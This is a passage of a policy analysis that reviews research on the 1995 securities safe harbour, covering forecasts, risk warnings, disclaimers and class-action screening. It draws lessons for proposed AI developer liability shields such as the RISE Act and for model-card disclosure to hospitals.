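Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, reached a different conclusion after counting earnings and sales forecasts from 523 computer hardware, software and drug companies. After the act, significantly more of these companies issued forecasts, and the average number per company rose. An earlier version of the study, described by Newswise (1998), covered 547 companies and 1,178 forecasts from 1994 and 1996, before and after the act. That is about one forecast per company per year, so even a large percentage rise would have meant few extra forecasts per company.

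The increase in disclosure came mainly from good news about the more distant future and bad news about the near future. Critics of the act had worried about the distant good news, because promises about the distant future are easy to make. Near-term bad news is the information shareholders need most. Companies also gave more detail, such as narrower ranges for expected sales.

Both accounts cover 1996, so timing doesn't explain the disagreement. The SEC's staff described public companies in general and every kind of forward-looking statement. Johnson and colleagues counted only earnings and sales forecasts, in industries where companies had good reason to fear lawsuits. If that fear was holding forecasts back anywhere, it was probably in those industries. Officials reading filings from the whole market could easily have missed a few hundred extra forecasts from technology and drug companies.

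Companies' own accounts of their disclosure are not a reliable guide. In April 1997, 181 corporate officers signed a letter to a congressman saying that, without protection in state courts, they could not give investors as much information as they wanted to. The letter came from the American Electronics Association, which represented electronics, software and information technology companies. Yet Johnson and colleagues' figures suggest that companies in much the same industries were already publishing more. The officers wanted Congress to act against state lawsuits, so they had a reason to play down what the first law had achieved.

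### Whether the act caused the increase

A comparison of 1994 with 1996 can't show on its own that the act caused the rise in forecasts. The act applied to all reporting companies at once, which left no similar group of American companies to compare them with. Technology companies were also booming by 1996. A company whose sales are growing fast has more good news to predict and more analysts asking for predictions, so it might have published more forecasts even under the old law. If forecasts had been unusually scarce in the early 1990s, part of the rise may have been a return to normal.

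Johnson and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by estimating how likely each company was to be sued. The companies at greatest risk increased their forecasting most, as one would expect if the act had reduced their fear of lawsuits. This is the best evidence in the study that the act had an effect, but it doesn't rule out the boom as the cause, because fast-growing companies with volatile share prices attract many securities suits and were also the companies the boom affected most.

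The study also tested the critics' prediction that managers would use their new freedom to publish overly optimistic forecasts. It found no significant change in the size or direction of forecast errors. This is reassuring, although some optimism could have gone unnoticed in a good year. If a manager predicted 20% growth without believing it, and the boom then raised growth to that level, her forecast would look accurate.

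Rogers and Stocken studied 600 companies between 1996 and 2000 and concluded that managers had strong incentives to slant their forecasts, according to Knowledge at Wharton. The safe harbour could protect these forecasts, but the study doesn't show that it made them worse, because all of those years came after the act.

### How the fear of lawsuits can make companies speak

Fear of lawsuits can prompt companies to disclose bad news, although the argument for the safe harbour assumes that it keeps them quiet. Investors also sue companies for keeping quiet, and a manager who knows that sales are falling can reduce the risk of such a lawsuit by warning investors early, before more of them buy shares at too high a price.

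Billings and colleagues (2021), in *Does litigation change managers' beliefs about the value of voluntarily disclosing bad news?*, examined 654 lawsuits from 2001 to 2015 over companies' earnings disclosures. In 280 of them, investors complained that managers had failed to warn them. After a lawsuit, companies published fewer forecasts overall than similar companies that had not been sued, but the drop was in good news, which they also published later. They published more bad news, and did so sooner. Many managers who had never issued forecasts began to do so. Earlier researchers had counted good and bad news together and concluded that lawsuits made managers disclose less.

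Billings and colleagues also describe two studies in which companies disclosed less after their risk of being sued fell, a finding that is awkward for supporters of liability shields. Naughton and co-authors found that companies issued fewer forecasts of both good and bad news after the Supreme Court's *Morrison* ruling, which stopped investors from suing under American securities law over shares bought on foreign exchanges. Houston and co-authors found fewer bad-news forecasts, and no change in good-news ones, after a Ninth Circuit ruling that lowered the risk of suits.

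These results may be compatible with the rise in forecasts after 1995. The safe harbour mostly rewards a company that issues a forecast with a warning, whereas the court rulings made companies safer even if they said nothing. If this explains the difference, a conditional shield should work better than a general cut in liability, provided the condition covers what people need to know.

The RISE Act makes immunity conditional on disclosure, but immunity also removes one of a developer's reasons to disclose more, or sooner, than the bill requires. A developer that faces negligence suits will want to warn hospitals as soon as it learns that its model recommends excessive doses for patients with weak kidneys. With immunity, it could wait for most of the 30 days the bill allows for updates, as long as no court found the delay reckless.

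### When warnings became compulsory

In 2005 the SEC began requiring companies to list their most significant risks in their annual reports. Until then, a company had to publish such a list only when it first sold shares to the public, though many did so every year to qualify for the safe harbour. Courts often accept these lists as meaningful cautionary statements. The new rule therefore gave some legal protection to companies that had never sought it, although the SEC had not intended this.

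The rule also allowed a comparison that the 1995 act had not. Of 4,410 companies, 3,084 had published their risks voluntarily between 2000 and 2005, so the rule changed little for them. The other 1,326 had published none. If legal protection encourages forecasts, these 1,326 companies should have increased their forecasting more than the others did.

Between 2004 and 2006–2010, the forward-looking passages in the newcomers' discussions of their own performance grew by 67%, from about 1,480 words to 2,480, while the volunteers' passages grew by 11%, from about 2,360 words to 2,630. The newcomers' tone also became about 5% more optimistic, compared with 2% for the volunteers, because the newcomers added good news rather than cutting bad news.

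The effect was larger among companies that had more to gain from protection. These were companies with volatile earnings, strong competition or high research spending, companies that investors had sued before, and companies in parts of the country where federal appeals judges were more likely to side with investors. Frontier AI developers fit much of that description, so they might respond strongly to a shield for forecasts.

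Share trading suggests that investors benefited. Dealers buy shares for slightly less than they sell them for, and they widen the gap when they fear the other trader knows more than they do. After 2005 the gap narrowed more for the newcomers than for the volunteers. Most of the link between longer risk lists and narrower gaps came directly from the lists, and about a fifth came from the extra good news that accompanied them. This split is rough because the calculation did not adjust for other differences between companies.

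The growth in forward-looking text is less impressive than it looks. Any sentence containing a word such as "will", "expect", "may" or "could" counted as forward-looking, whether it was a sales forecast or a lawyer's hedge. The typical company's forward-looking passages contained only 13 positive words, so a rise of over a quarter could mean only three or four more. The newcomers were also older, larger and more profitable than the volunteers, although the result held when researchers matched similar companies.

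For AI, this evidence favours combining a liability shield with compulsory disclosure over offering a shield alone. The newcomers had ignored the 1995 safe harbour for years and wrote more about the future only after the SEC made them publish warnings. If a state that already required developers to publish test results also protected their forecasts from liability, developers would probably say more about what they expect of their models. It is unclear whether a hospital using a dosing model needs more optimistic forecasts about it.

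### Warnings that accumulate

In January 1997 the SEC's chairman, Arthur Levitt, complained that companies were using the safe harbour to publish "even more boilerplate". Later research found that the quality of warnings varied with how much a company had to fear.

Nelson and Pritchard (2007), in *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure*, studied the warnings that companies wrote to qualify for the safe harbour. Companies at greater risk of a lawsuit wrote longer warnings, changed them more from year to year and used more readable language. But when a company's risk of a lawsuit fell, it kept the warnings it had added. That makes sense because a lawyer gains almost nothing by deleting an old warning, and will have to explain the deletion if what it warned of then happens.

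Nelson and Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) compares these voluntary warnings with the compulsory ones. Before 2005, companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote clearly better warnings than companies at low risk. The paper reports that this gap closed under the SEC's rule because low-risk companies improved. High-risk companies' warnings had also been more informative about how risky the business was, but that difference disappeared under the rule too.

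This can be read as a success or a failure for the rule. It brought weak warnings closer to the standard of good ones. But when warnings were voluntary, a long and careful list suggested that a company had something to worry about, and investors lost that signal once every company had to publish one. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that, for some companies, voluntary disclosure is no substitute for a legal requirement.

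The same would probably be true of developers under the RISE Act, which lets them choose whether to disclose. A large developer with many hospital customers could lose a lot in court, so it would have a strong reason to write a good model card. A small one with no money to pay damages gains little from immunity, so it may publish nothing, even if its model is more dangerous.

Many companies identify their forecasts for the safe harbour with a sentence saying that words such as "believe" and "expect" mark forward-looking statements. *Protecting Forward Looking Statements* (De la Parra, Ramesh and Gaulin, 2020) searched 132,303 annual reports for these word lists. The share of reports with one rose from 13% to 91% in the two decades after the act, partly because companies copied others in their industry. The researchers think the lists are more than boilerplate, since companies vary the words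 with their circumstances. Companies with volatile share prices, for instance, avoid words that suggest firm numbers. Even so, the lists are nearly a pure formality, because investors already know that "expect" refers to the future.

Risk sections now make up about an eighth of the average annual report. *Forward-Looking Statements* (2024), a guide by the law firm Venable, advises companies to review and adjust their safe-harbour templates regularly. The advice is sensible, but it also shows that companies usually start from a template.

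### How disclaimers affect readers

The safe harbour rests partly on the idea that investors can protect themselves once they have been warned. Asay and Hales tested this idea in two experiments (CPA Practice Advisor, *Forward-Looking Statements Still Mislead Investors, Despite Disclaimers*, 2018). They recruited ordinary people online, not professional investors.

In one experiment, 241 people read a short description of an invented drinks company and valued its shares on a scale from 0 to 100. They then read a press release that reported disappointing earnings but gave reasons to expect better. Half of the releases included a 120-word disclaimer telling readers not to rely unduly on the forecasts. People who saw the disclaimer rated the information as less reliable (4.86 on a seven-point scale, against 5.36 for the others), but both groups then lowered their valuations by roughly the same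 amount.

The researchers also found that people valued the company markedly higher after reading a release with optimistic forecasts than after reading one without them.

In the other experiment, 200 people imagined that they had bought more shares because of the press release and then lost a substantial amount. The researchers told half of them that the managers had apparently known the forecasts were false or misleading. In that half, those who had seen a disclaimer felt less entitled to compensation (3.86 on a seven-point scale, against 4.35 for those who had not). A disclaimer may therefore also protect a company outside court, by making people the company has deceived less inclined to complain.

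The participants were amateurs with no money at stake, and professional investors may respond differently. The disclaimer was also general, the kind that courts often find inadequate. Asay and Hales suggest that warnings would work better in plain English and next to the forecast they qualify, but their experiments did not test this.

A hospital doctor is an expert on blood thinners but usually not on AI models. If she reads in the model card that the model "may occasionally give incorrect doses", she may well trust it a little less in general and still prescribe the dose on the screen. A warning shown beside the dose, and only for patients with weak kidneys, would be more likely to change what she does. The RISE Act requires developers to document known limitations clearly, but it does not require them to warn her when she sees the dose.

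### Forecasts in place of facts

The safe harbour protects forecasts but not statements of fact, which gives a cautious company a reason to publish more forecasts and fewer facts. Accounting rules limit this in financial reports by requiring companies to publish the facts. Environmental reporting is a closer parallel to AI, since American companies have largely been free to choose whether to publish past emissions, future targets, both or neither.

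Robinson, Skinner and Wang (2023), in *Litigation Risk and Environmental Disclosure Decisions*, studied what happened after a company was sued over its environmental disclosures. For each of seven suitable lawsuits, they compared other companies in the same narrow industry, which would have noticed the suit and worried about their own statements, with companies elsewhere in the same broad sector. The data covered 23,054 company-quarters, from two years before each lawsuit to two years after.

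The researchers searched managers' prepared remarks on earnings calls for sentences about the environment and separated those about the future from the rest. On average, about a quarter of the words were in sentences about the future. After a lawsuit against a similar company, that share rose by 3.4 percentage points relative to the comparison group, an increase of about 13%. Companies said more about the future and less about the past, and they referred to more distant dates.

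Anyone who obtains a company's records can catch a misstatement of last year's emissions, but a promise to reach a target by 2050 can't be broken before then. Courts have also dismissed some such promises as too vague to sue over. Robinson and colleagues also found that companies became more likely to publish an emissions target and less likely to publish past emissions. Both results were weaker, and were no longer statistically significant when the researchers compared each company only with itself over time.

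Companies' estimated emissions didn't change after the lawsuits, so a change in their practices doesn't explain their shift towards talking about the future. Environmental lawsuits unrelated to disclosure produced no such shift. The shift was larger after lawsuits that received more press coverage, which makes sense if managers were reacting to news of the cases.

The evidence comes from only seven lawsuits, three of them involving Exxon, although the main result held when the researchers dropped the two later Exxon cases. Environmental sentences made up less than 2% of the calls, so the change amounted to a few words per call. The published version of the study, *Does Litigation Risk Shape Environmental Disclosure Decisions?* (2025), reports mixed evidence on whether companies said more or less about the environment overall. It still finds that companies shifted towards statements about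 the future, and describes the result as less verifiable disclosure.

Other research makes it hard to say whether more or fewer lawsuits would improve disclosure. According to The Fashion Law's *Snapshot*, Lei, Shu and Thomas found that when the expected cost of shareholder suits fell, companies did not publish more reports on their environmental, social and governance (ESG) performance, but wrote them in a more optimistic tone. *Litigation Risk and Greenwashing* found, however, that companies exaggerated their environmental virtues more in regions with more liberal judges, where environmental lawsuits were more common. The effect was stronger where outside oversight was weak. Companies seem to adapt their language to the legal risk they face, but not in ways that reliably help readers.

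Leaving enforcement to a regulator, as the 1995 act partly does, may also discourage disclosure. According to the University of Maryland's business school (Maryland Smith, 2025), Zakota studied more than 60,000 earnings calls by 2,811 companies and found that scrutiny from the Environmental Protection Agency reduced the quantity and quality of their voluntary environmental disclosures by 18% on average.

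An AI developer would face the same choice as these companies if the law protected its forecasts but not its factual claims. It could write that its model made 40 dosing mistakes in a test of ten thousand answers, which its own logs might contradict. Or it could write that it expects mistakes to be rare and is working to make them rarer. Its lawyers would prefer the second statement, but a hospital could do very little with it. The hospital could use the test result to decide how carefully its pharmacists should check the model's answers.

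Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 protects failed forecasts, so developers would have less incentive to favour forecasts than under a copy of the securities safe harbour. They would still have some, because the RISE Act allows suits over known falsehoods, which are easier to prove about a past test than about a forecast.

Legislators could counter this by protecting a developer only if it publishes how many questions it tested, what kinds of patient they covered, which version of the model it used and how many answers were wrong. The developer could still add forecasts, but not in place of these results. The bill partly does this by requiring a description of the product's performance and evaluation methods, but it does not specify which figures to publish.

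### Companies outside the safe harbour

Initial public offerings provide another comparison, because the safe harbour excludes them. American companies going public this way rarely put sales or profit forecasts in the prospectus, where even an innocent misstatement can make them liable.

A private company can also go public by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell company that has already listed its shares and raised money to buy a business. During the SPAC boom of 2020 and 2021, companies that merged this way commonly published forecasts for several years ahead, including some that had hardly sold anything yet.

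The safe harbour excludes blank-cheque companies, but the SEC's definition of that term covered only companies that issued penny stocks. Many SPACs therefore considered their forecasts protected. In January 2024 the SEC adopted a rule that removed the protection from SPACs and required them to explain the assumptions behind their forecasts.

Private companies therefore tended to publish forecasts when they thought the law protected them, and to leave them out when it plainly did not. Supporters of the safe harbour would predict this, but critics feared it because many of these companies had no record against which investors could judge the forecasts.

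However, the two routes differed in more than legal protection. A SPAC's directors have to persuade its shareholders to accept a merger, and they usually disclose the forecasts they used to value the business. Companies with distant profits and an exciting story also had more reason to choose a SPAC, and they might have published bold forecasts under any rule that allowed it.

The effects of the 2024 rule are also hard to isolate. The boom had ended well before the SEC adopted the rule, and the agency had proposed it in March 2022, so companies and their lawyers had time to adjust. The rule also removed protection and required better explanations at the same time, so if companies made fewer or more accurate forecasts, it would be unclear which change was the cause.

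Congress's caution about new listings may still be worth copying. A legislature could refuse to protect forecasts about a new kind of model until the developer had published, for example, a year of results that readers could compare with its earlier predictions. This would give developers with a record of accurate forecasts an advantage over newcomers making bold claims.

### What to expect of model cards

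If Congress passed the RISE Act, developers that sell to hospitals and law firms would probably publish more than they do now, because they would gain most from the immunity. Their model cards would also become more alike. Companies copied each other's safe-harbour language without being told to, and the bill would give developers more reason to copy by measuring each card against those of the developer's peers.

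Old warnings would tend to stay in the cards after the developer had fixed the problems they described. The bill's weak penalty for late updates would do little to prevent this. A doctor looking for the warning about weak kidneys might have to read past a dozen others about mistakes the model no longer makes.

The securities studies are a poor guide to whether the cards would be accurate. Johnson and colleagues could check forecasts because every public company later reports its earnings and sales under common accounting rules. Hospitals do not publish a comparable count of a model's dosing mistakes. A developer that predicted too low an error rate might never be proved wrong, so it would have less reason to be careful than a company forecasting next quarter's sales.

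AI models also have no equivalent of the share price. Professional investors read annual reports and trade on what they learn, which moves the share price and so helps investors who never read the reports. A hospital's purchasing department might protect patients in a similar way by refusing to buy a model with a vague model card. But it buys for the whole hospital, and a model that is safe for most patients can still be dangerous for the few with weak kidneys.

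The effect of an AI shield would be hard to measure. The research on the 2005 rule drew on more than four thousand companies, most of which changed slowly. Only a few companies train frontier models, and they release new ones so often that a longer model card might be due to a more complicated model, a new European rule or a competitor's example rather than the shield. Legislators could make this easier by having developers run the same set of tests and publish the results for a year or two before the shield took effect, as a baseline for later model cards.

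## What the safe harbour did to lawsuits

Congress wanted the 1995 act to encourage forecasts and to stop lawyers from suing a company merely because its share price had fallen. Investors now sue about as often as they did before the act, but courts dismiss far more of their cases. The suits that lawyers stopped filing seem to have included many strong ones.

### How many suits investors file

The number of suits fell at first. Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard (2002), in *Do the Merits Matter More?*, counted 13 class actions against computer hardware and software companies in 1995, 6 in 1996 and 17 in 1997. Choi, Nelson and Pritchard (2009), in *The Screening Effect of the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act*, attribute most of the early drop to plaintiffs moving to state courts, which Congress stopped with the Securities Litigation Uniform Standards Act of 1998.

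Federal filings then returned to their old level and in some years exceeded it. *Did the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Work?* (Perino, 2003) used a database of 1,449 class actions from 1996 to 2001, or about 240 a year. That total probably includes several hundred nearly identical suits from 2001 over how banks had allotted shares in new listings.

Recent figures are similar. Investors filed 207 suits in 2025, compared with a yearly average of 227 from 1997 to 2024, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings*. Filings passed 400 a year between 2017 and 2019, but nearly half of those suits challenged mergers. The report's 2026 half-year edition counts 121 suits from January to June, up from 93 in the previous six months.

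Dismissals have risen much more clearly. They made up 19.4% of outcomes for suits filed between 1991 and 1995, according to Mondaq (2007). By the end of 2025, courts had dismissed 56% of the federal suits filed in 2021, excluding suits about AI and mergers, and 37% had settled. The figures come from different databases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

The outcomes of securities class actions still vary from year to year. In 2025 dismissals rose and fewer cases settled, but the median settlement was the highest in ten years, according to The D&O Diary's *NERA Securities Class Action Lawsuit Filings Declined in 2025* (2026). Dismissals fell slightly in the first half of 2026, according to Cooley's *Securities Class Action Trends* (2026).

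A steady number of suits and a higher dismissal rate could mean that lawyers file as many weak cases as before and judges now dismiss more of them, or that companies commit more fraud and judges dismiss good cases for lack of evidence. Johnson and colleagues' 2002 draft mentions a more cynical possibility: lawyers may be unable to tell fraud from bad luck without seeing a company's files, so if fewer of their cases reach discovery, they need to file more to find the same number of frauds. We can't tell from the number of suits which explanation is right.

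### What investors sue over

The allegations in the complaints changed a good deal after the act. In the 2002 draft, which covers 119 suits against computer companies, the share alleging accounting fraud rose from 27% to 57%, and the share alleging that insiders had sold stock while the price was inflated rose from 33% to 75%. Choi and colleagues studied a broader group of companies and found that the share alleging a false forecast fell from 75% to 61%.

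The safe harbour made forecasts harder to attack, and the pleading rule required facts that pointed to fraud, so lawyers had reason to shift their complaints towards accounting restatements and executives' share sales. A company that restates its accounts admits that the earlier figures were materially wrong. Executives must publish most of their share sales, which can suggest a motive for keeping the price high. Lawyers can obtain both kinds of evidence without seeing the company's internal documents.

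But a lawyer can allege accounting fraud without good evidence. To find out whether the allegations had become more accurate, Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard compared each sued company with one in the same industry that had not been sued, though its shares had fallen by a similar amount in one day. Restated accounts helped to predict which company investors would sue after the act, but not before it. After the act, they also helped to predict which suits would settle for more than $2 million, roughly what it might cost to defend a case.

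The evidence on insider selling is less clear. In the draft, lawyers seemed to respond to the total number of shares that executives had sold. But courts look for *unusual* sales, because executives paid in shares regularly sell them for innocent reasons. The final version, *Do the Merits Matter More?* (Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard, 2007), reports that suits were more closely linked to unusual selling after the act. It also confirms the shift away from suits over earnings forecasts.

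Supporters of the act can fairly cite these results as evidence that lawyers chose their targets more carefully. But the results don't cover the cases that lawyers stopped bringing. A company can commit fraud without restating its accounts and without its executives selling any shares.

### The suits that lawyers stopped filing

Choi and colleagues estimated how many suits were missing, since suits that lawyers never filed can't be counted. They collected 98 suits from 1991–1995 and 121 from 1996–2000, leaving out suits over initial public offerings. About half were against computer companies. They paired each sued company with a similar company that had not been sued, much as Johnson, Nelson and Pritchard had done.

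They used the later pairs to build a statistical model of how lawyers chose their targets under the PSLRA. The model estimated a company's chance of being sued from its size, how heavily investors traded its shares, how far the price had fallen, its forecasts, its insiders' share sales and the make-up of its board. It also included hard evidence, meaning that the company had announced a restatement, or the public knew of an SEC investigation, before anyone sued. The model correctly classified 82% of the later companies as sued or not sued. Hard evidence multiplied the odds of a suit by about eleven, other things being equal.

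The researchers then applied this model to the companies from 1991–1995 to estimate how many would have faced investor lawsuits if the PSLRA had already been in force.

To separate weak suits from strong ones, they classed a suit as a nuisance if the court dismissed it or it settled for less than 0.5% of the company's market value, which is $5 million for a company worth $1 billion. They treated larger settlements as a sign that the case had some merit, since a company has little reason to pay much more than it would cost to defend itself.

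The table gives the main results. Each group includes the matched companies that nobody sued, so the share sued is about half by design. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the act had made no difference.

| Companies from 1991–1995 | Number | Actually sued | Predicted under the PSLRA | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuisance suits | 80 | 50% | 41% | 0.27 |
| Stronger suits | 112 | 51% | 36% | 0.03 |
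| Stronger suits, no hard evidence | 104 | 48% | 33% | 0.03 |
| Stronger suits, hard evidence | 8 | 88% | 73% | 0.52 |
| Stronger suits, neither hard evidence nor unusual insider selling | 88 | 50% | 33% | 0.02 |
| Stronger suits, hard evidence or unusual insider selling | 24 | 54% | 49% | 0.77 |

Investors had sued about 57 of the 112 companies in the stronger group. The model predicted about 40 suits under the PSLRA, roughly 30% fewer. This is the screening effect, the loss of suits that would have won a substantial settlement under the old rules. Nuisance suits, which Congress had meant to stop, did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

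That contrast doesn't show that the act reduced strong suits more than nuisance suits, because the researchers didn't test the difference between the two falls. The model did predict fewer nuisance suits, about 33 instead of 40, and with only 80 companies a real fall of that size could easily miss statistical significance. It is safer to conclude that the act discouraged many strong suits, and that there is no sign it spared them as Congress had intended.

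The predicted share of companies sued fell by 15 percentage points both among companies with hard evidence and among those without it. Only the fall among companies without hard evidence is statistically significant, but the other group contains just eight companies. The last two rows better support the view that lawsuits fell more where investors had less to rely on. The share fell by 17 points where they had neither hard evidence nor unusual insider selling, and by only 5 where they had at least one of these.

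A large settlement doesn't prove fraud, because a frightened board or its insurer may pay millions to end a case that it would probably have won. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the test with higher settlement thresholds, looking only at companies without hard evidence or unusual insider selling. When they counted only settlements worth at least 4% of a company's market value, the share sued fell from 57% to a predicted 24%. That group had only 23 companies, but if the missing suits had mostly been nuisance suits that settled for too much, one would expect the effect to shrink as the threshold rose.

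A harder problem is that the method attributes to the act every difference between the two periods that the model doesn't adjust for. The later period included the technology boom, when trading was heavier and price falls were sharper. The model adjusts for both, but not for everything else that may have changed in how lawyers chose cases.

The researchers found much weaker evidence of screening after lawyers had filed suit. Of the earlier suits, 59% ended in more than a nuisance settlement, and the researchers predicted that 47% would have done so under the PSLRA, a difference that could easily be chance. Among suits with neither hard evidence nor unusual insider selling, the actual figure was 56% and the predicted one 39%, with a p-value of 0.07. Lawyers in these cases usually earn a share of any settlement and nothing if they lose, so it makes sense that they would drop a doubtful case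 before spending money on it.

### Suits over new listings

Choi (2004), in *Do the Merits Matter Less After the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act?*, had already found a similar pattern among 3,776 companies that went public between 1990 and 1999. Investors sued 5.73% of those that listed before the act and 4.25% of those that listed after it.

Lawyers lost interest mainly in smaller cases. Among companies whose buyers lost between $20 million and $40 million in the first year after listing, the share that investors sued fell from 21% to 9%. Investigating a small fraud costs a lawyer about as much as investigating a large one, so a law that raises this cost makes small cases unprofitable first, even though the fraud may be just as bad for the people who bought the shares.

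Two of Choi's examples show the difference hard evidence makes. Jenny Craig, a chain of diet centres, went public in 1991. Investors soon sued, alleging that it had forecast a 20% jump in business while knowing that the market was saturated. They had no restatement or SEC investigation to support their claim, but the company settled for $9.5 million. Paracelsus Healthcare went public in August 1996, after the act passed, and announced in October that it expected to restate its results. Three law firms sued two days later, and five more followed within about five weeks.

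Before the act, 7% of sued companies had hard evidence against them when investors filed, compared with 30% afterwards. Once hard evidence appeared, lawyers waited an average of 48 days to sue, down from 145. Lawsuits increasingly followed up wrongdoing that a company or regulator had already made public. Such suits help compensate investors but do less to uncover fraud.

Choi also estimated how the older cases without hard evidence would have ended under the PSLRA. About 65% had settled for more than $2 million. The model predicted that 46% would have done so under the PSLRA, or 24% after a correction for unmeasured differences between the companies that investors sued and those they didn't. Both predictions are below the actual rate, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the statistical method.

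### How much of this the safe harbour caused

The PSLRA changed several rules at once, so none of these studies can isolate the effect of the safe harbour. Besides the pleading rule and the discovery stay, the act gave the investor with the most money at stake priority to lead a class action, which made it harder for lawyers to use a friendly client with a few shares. It required judges to check for frivolous claims at the end of a case and penalise the lawyers responsible. It also reduced what auditors and outside directors might have to pay if they were less to blame.

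Choi's results suggest that the act's other rules accounted for much of the screening of lawsuits. The safe harbour excludes initial public offerings, yet lawyers still became less willing to bring cases over them without hard evidence. The act's rule on pleading state of mind doesn't formally apply to the main claim in these cases, although some courts demanded similar detail when investors also alleged fraud. The discovery stay applied to all of these suits, which makes it a likely cause.

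The safe harbour's own effect should appear in suits over forecasts. Choi and colleagues looked at 23 companies in their stronger group that had warned of poor earnings and had neither hard evidence nor unusual insider selling against them. Investors had sued 87% of these companies, and the model predicted that they would have sued 63% under the PSLRA. We would expect a drop if the safe harbour worked, but the p-value is 0.08 and the group is tiny.

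Cazier, Merkley and Treu (2019), in *When are Firms Sued for Qualitative Disclosures?*, avoided the before-and-after problem by comparing different kinds of statement under the same law. They measured how optimistic companies sounded when describing the future and when describing anything else. Optimism about the future was much less closely related to later suits than optimism elsewhere, and on average it had no significant link with suits. But in two federal circuits whose courts had narrowed the safe harbour, companies that sounded more optimistic about the future were more likely to be sued. This is better evidence that the safe harbour itself protects companies, though the study measured their choice of words, not whether their forecasts were honest.

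Investors have nevertheless kept suing over forecasts. From 2004 to 2018, 57% of filings challenged qualitative forward-looking statements, which describe the future in words instead of figures. According to *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation*, by Flores, Starykh and Velikova, 43% of new suits in 2025 included an allegation about missed earnings guidance, a five-year high.

These figures can be reconciled with Cazier and colleagues' results. Nearly every public company says something hopeful about its future, and a lawyer who already has evidence of false accounts can add a complaint about a forecast with almost no extra work, so the forecast appears in a lawsuit it didn't cause. Choi and colleagues report from the 2007 study that suits based only on a failed forecast became much rarer after the act. The safe harbour therefore protects a company best when investors can complain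 only about a failed forecast.

### Whether shareholders gained

Investors own the companies they sue, so share prices might show whether they expected to benefit from the act. Choi and colleagues describe two studies of these prices, by Spiess and Tkac and by Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson. Both found that prices in the industries they examined fell on news that President Clinton would veto the bill and rose when Congress overrode him. The gains were larger for companies with a high overall risk of being sued, but smaller for those more likely to face a suit over actual fraud. This suggests that shareholders welcomed protection from weak suits but still valued the threat of suits over actual fraud.

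Ali and Kallapur read the same events differently, arguing that prices had risen in response to the veto, not the override, which would mean that shareholders thought the act would harm them. They also found that prices fell, after adjusting for the wider market, from just before the vote on the final bill until just after it became law. The veto and the override came so close together that it is hard to say which moved prices. Even in the favourable evidence, the gain at the Senate's override appeared only among drug companies, not among computer companies, which investors often sued.

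Even a clearer result would be of little use to legislators considering an AI shield. Shareholders receive the compensation in a securities suit, but they also bear much of its cost through the company they own. A patient injured by a wrong dose would get none of the money a shield saved the developer. The developer's share price might rise on news of a shield because injured patients would receive less compensation.

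### Investor suits over AI

Investors already sue companies over what they say about AI. Cornerstone Research counted 15 such suits in 2024, roughly double the number in 2023, then 16 in 2025 and 15 in the first half of 2026. Skadden's *AI-Related Claims and Other Securities Litigation Trends to Watch* notes that many concern "AI-washing", in which a company misrepresents its use of AI.

The category is broader than that name suggests. Of the 15 suits in early 2026, seven concerned the development of AI, five concerned data centres and four concerned chips or other infrastructure, with some overlap. None concerned self-driving vehicles, though some had in earlier years. AI suits accounted for 13% of ordinary filings but 73% of the market value that companies lost when the bad news came out, because a few defendants were very large.

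The next table shows how the older suits stood at the end of 2025.

| Year filed | AI suits | Dismissed | Settled | Continuing | Other suits dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 8 | 38% | 50% | 13% | 56% |
| 2022 | 6 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 51% |
| 2023 | 7 | 57% | 14% | 29% | 46% |
| 2024 | 15 | 33% | 7% | 60% | 36% |

Cornerstone Research reports that courts dismissed AI suits from 2021 and 2022 less often than other suits. But those two years include only 14 AI suits, and courts dismissed AI suits from 2023 more often than others. The percentages for all four years imply that 14 AI suits had ended in dismissal, 8 had settled and 14 were still going. Courts had therefore dismissed nearly two thirds of the finished cases, which is close to the rate for securities suits in general, so these figures don't suggest that judges have a special rule for AI.

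In September 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed a suit by Tesla shareholders, who accused the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, of exaggerating how safe and capable its driver-assistance software was. She treated several statements about what the software would do in the future as protected forecasts. She found that the shareholders had not set out enough facts to show that the other statements were false or that Musk knew they were.

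The second part of that ruling matters more for AI developers because it concerns claims that the safe harbour doesn't protect. A company's crash records and test results would help show whether its software was as safe as it said, but shareholders can't demand them until their complaint survives a motion to dismiss. The investors who sued General Motors over "Level 4" autonomy had an easier task because they could compare the claim with a published engineering definition.

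### What a plaintiff needs before discovery

Keeping developers liable for misrepresentation deters lying only if plaintiffs can find enough evidence to start a case. Suppose the developer of the dosing model could save $1 million by making up the pharmacists' check, but would have to pay $20 million if patients proved it had lied. If the developer cares only about money, the threat of a lawsuit will deter it only if the chance of being caught and successfully sued is above 5%.

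Securities plaintiffs can draw on restated accounts, published share sales and SEC investigations, which patients would not have. Even so, the PSLRA seems to have discouraged many of the stronger suits where these sources turned up no evidence. A developer that finds a false claim in its model card could replace the card, and a patient might never learn that the text had changed. If she had to prove her case before seeing any documents, most suits over false claims about testing would probably resemble the ones lawyers stopped bringing after 1995.

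Neither the RISE Act nor SB 3444 contains a discovery stay, but federal courts already require anyone alleging fraud to identify the false statement and explain why it was false. The patient could easily quote the sentence about ten thousand dosing answers, but without inside evidence she would struggle to explain why it was false.

The size of the claim also matters. The lawyers in Choi's study gave up suing over listings on which investors had lost tens of millions of dollars. A patient who recovers from a bleed may have a claim worth far less, and she can't easily join a class action with patients whose injuries and treatment differed. A shield that made her lawyer investigate the developer's testing before filing could make her case too expensive to bring, even if no judge ever applied the immunity.

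Legislators who want judges to dismiss weak cases early could still let plaintiffs see a narrow set of documents first. If a patient challenges a specific claim in a model card, the judge could order the developer to produce only the records behind that claim. For the pharmacists' check, these might be the questions, the answers and the reviewers' names. An honest developer should be able to find these records quickly, at a small fraction of the cost of full discovery.

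## How a false AI disclosure would be found out

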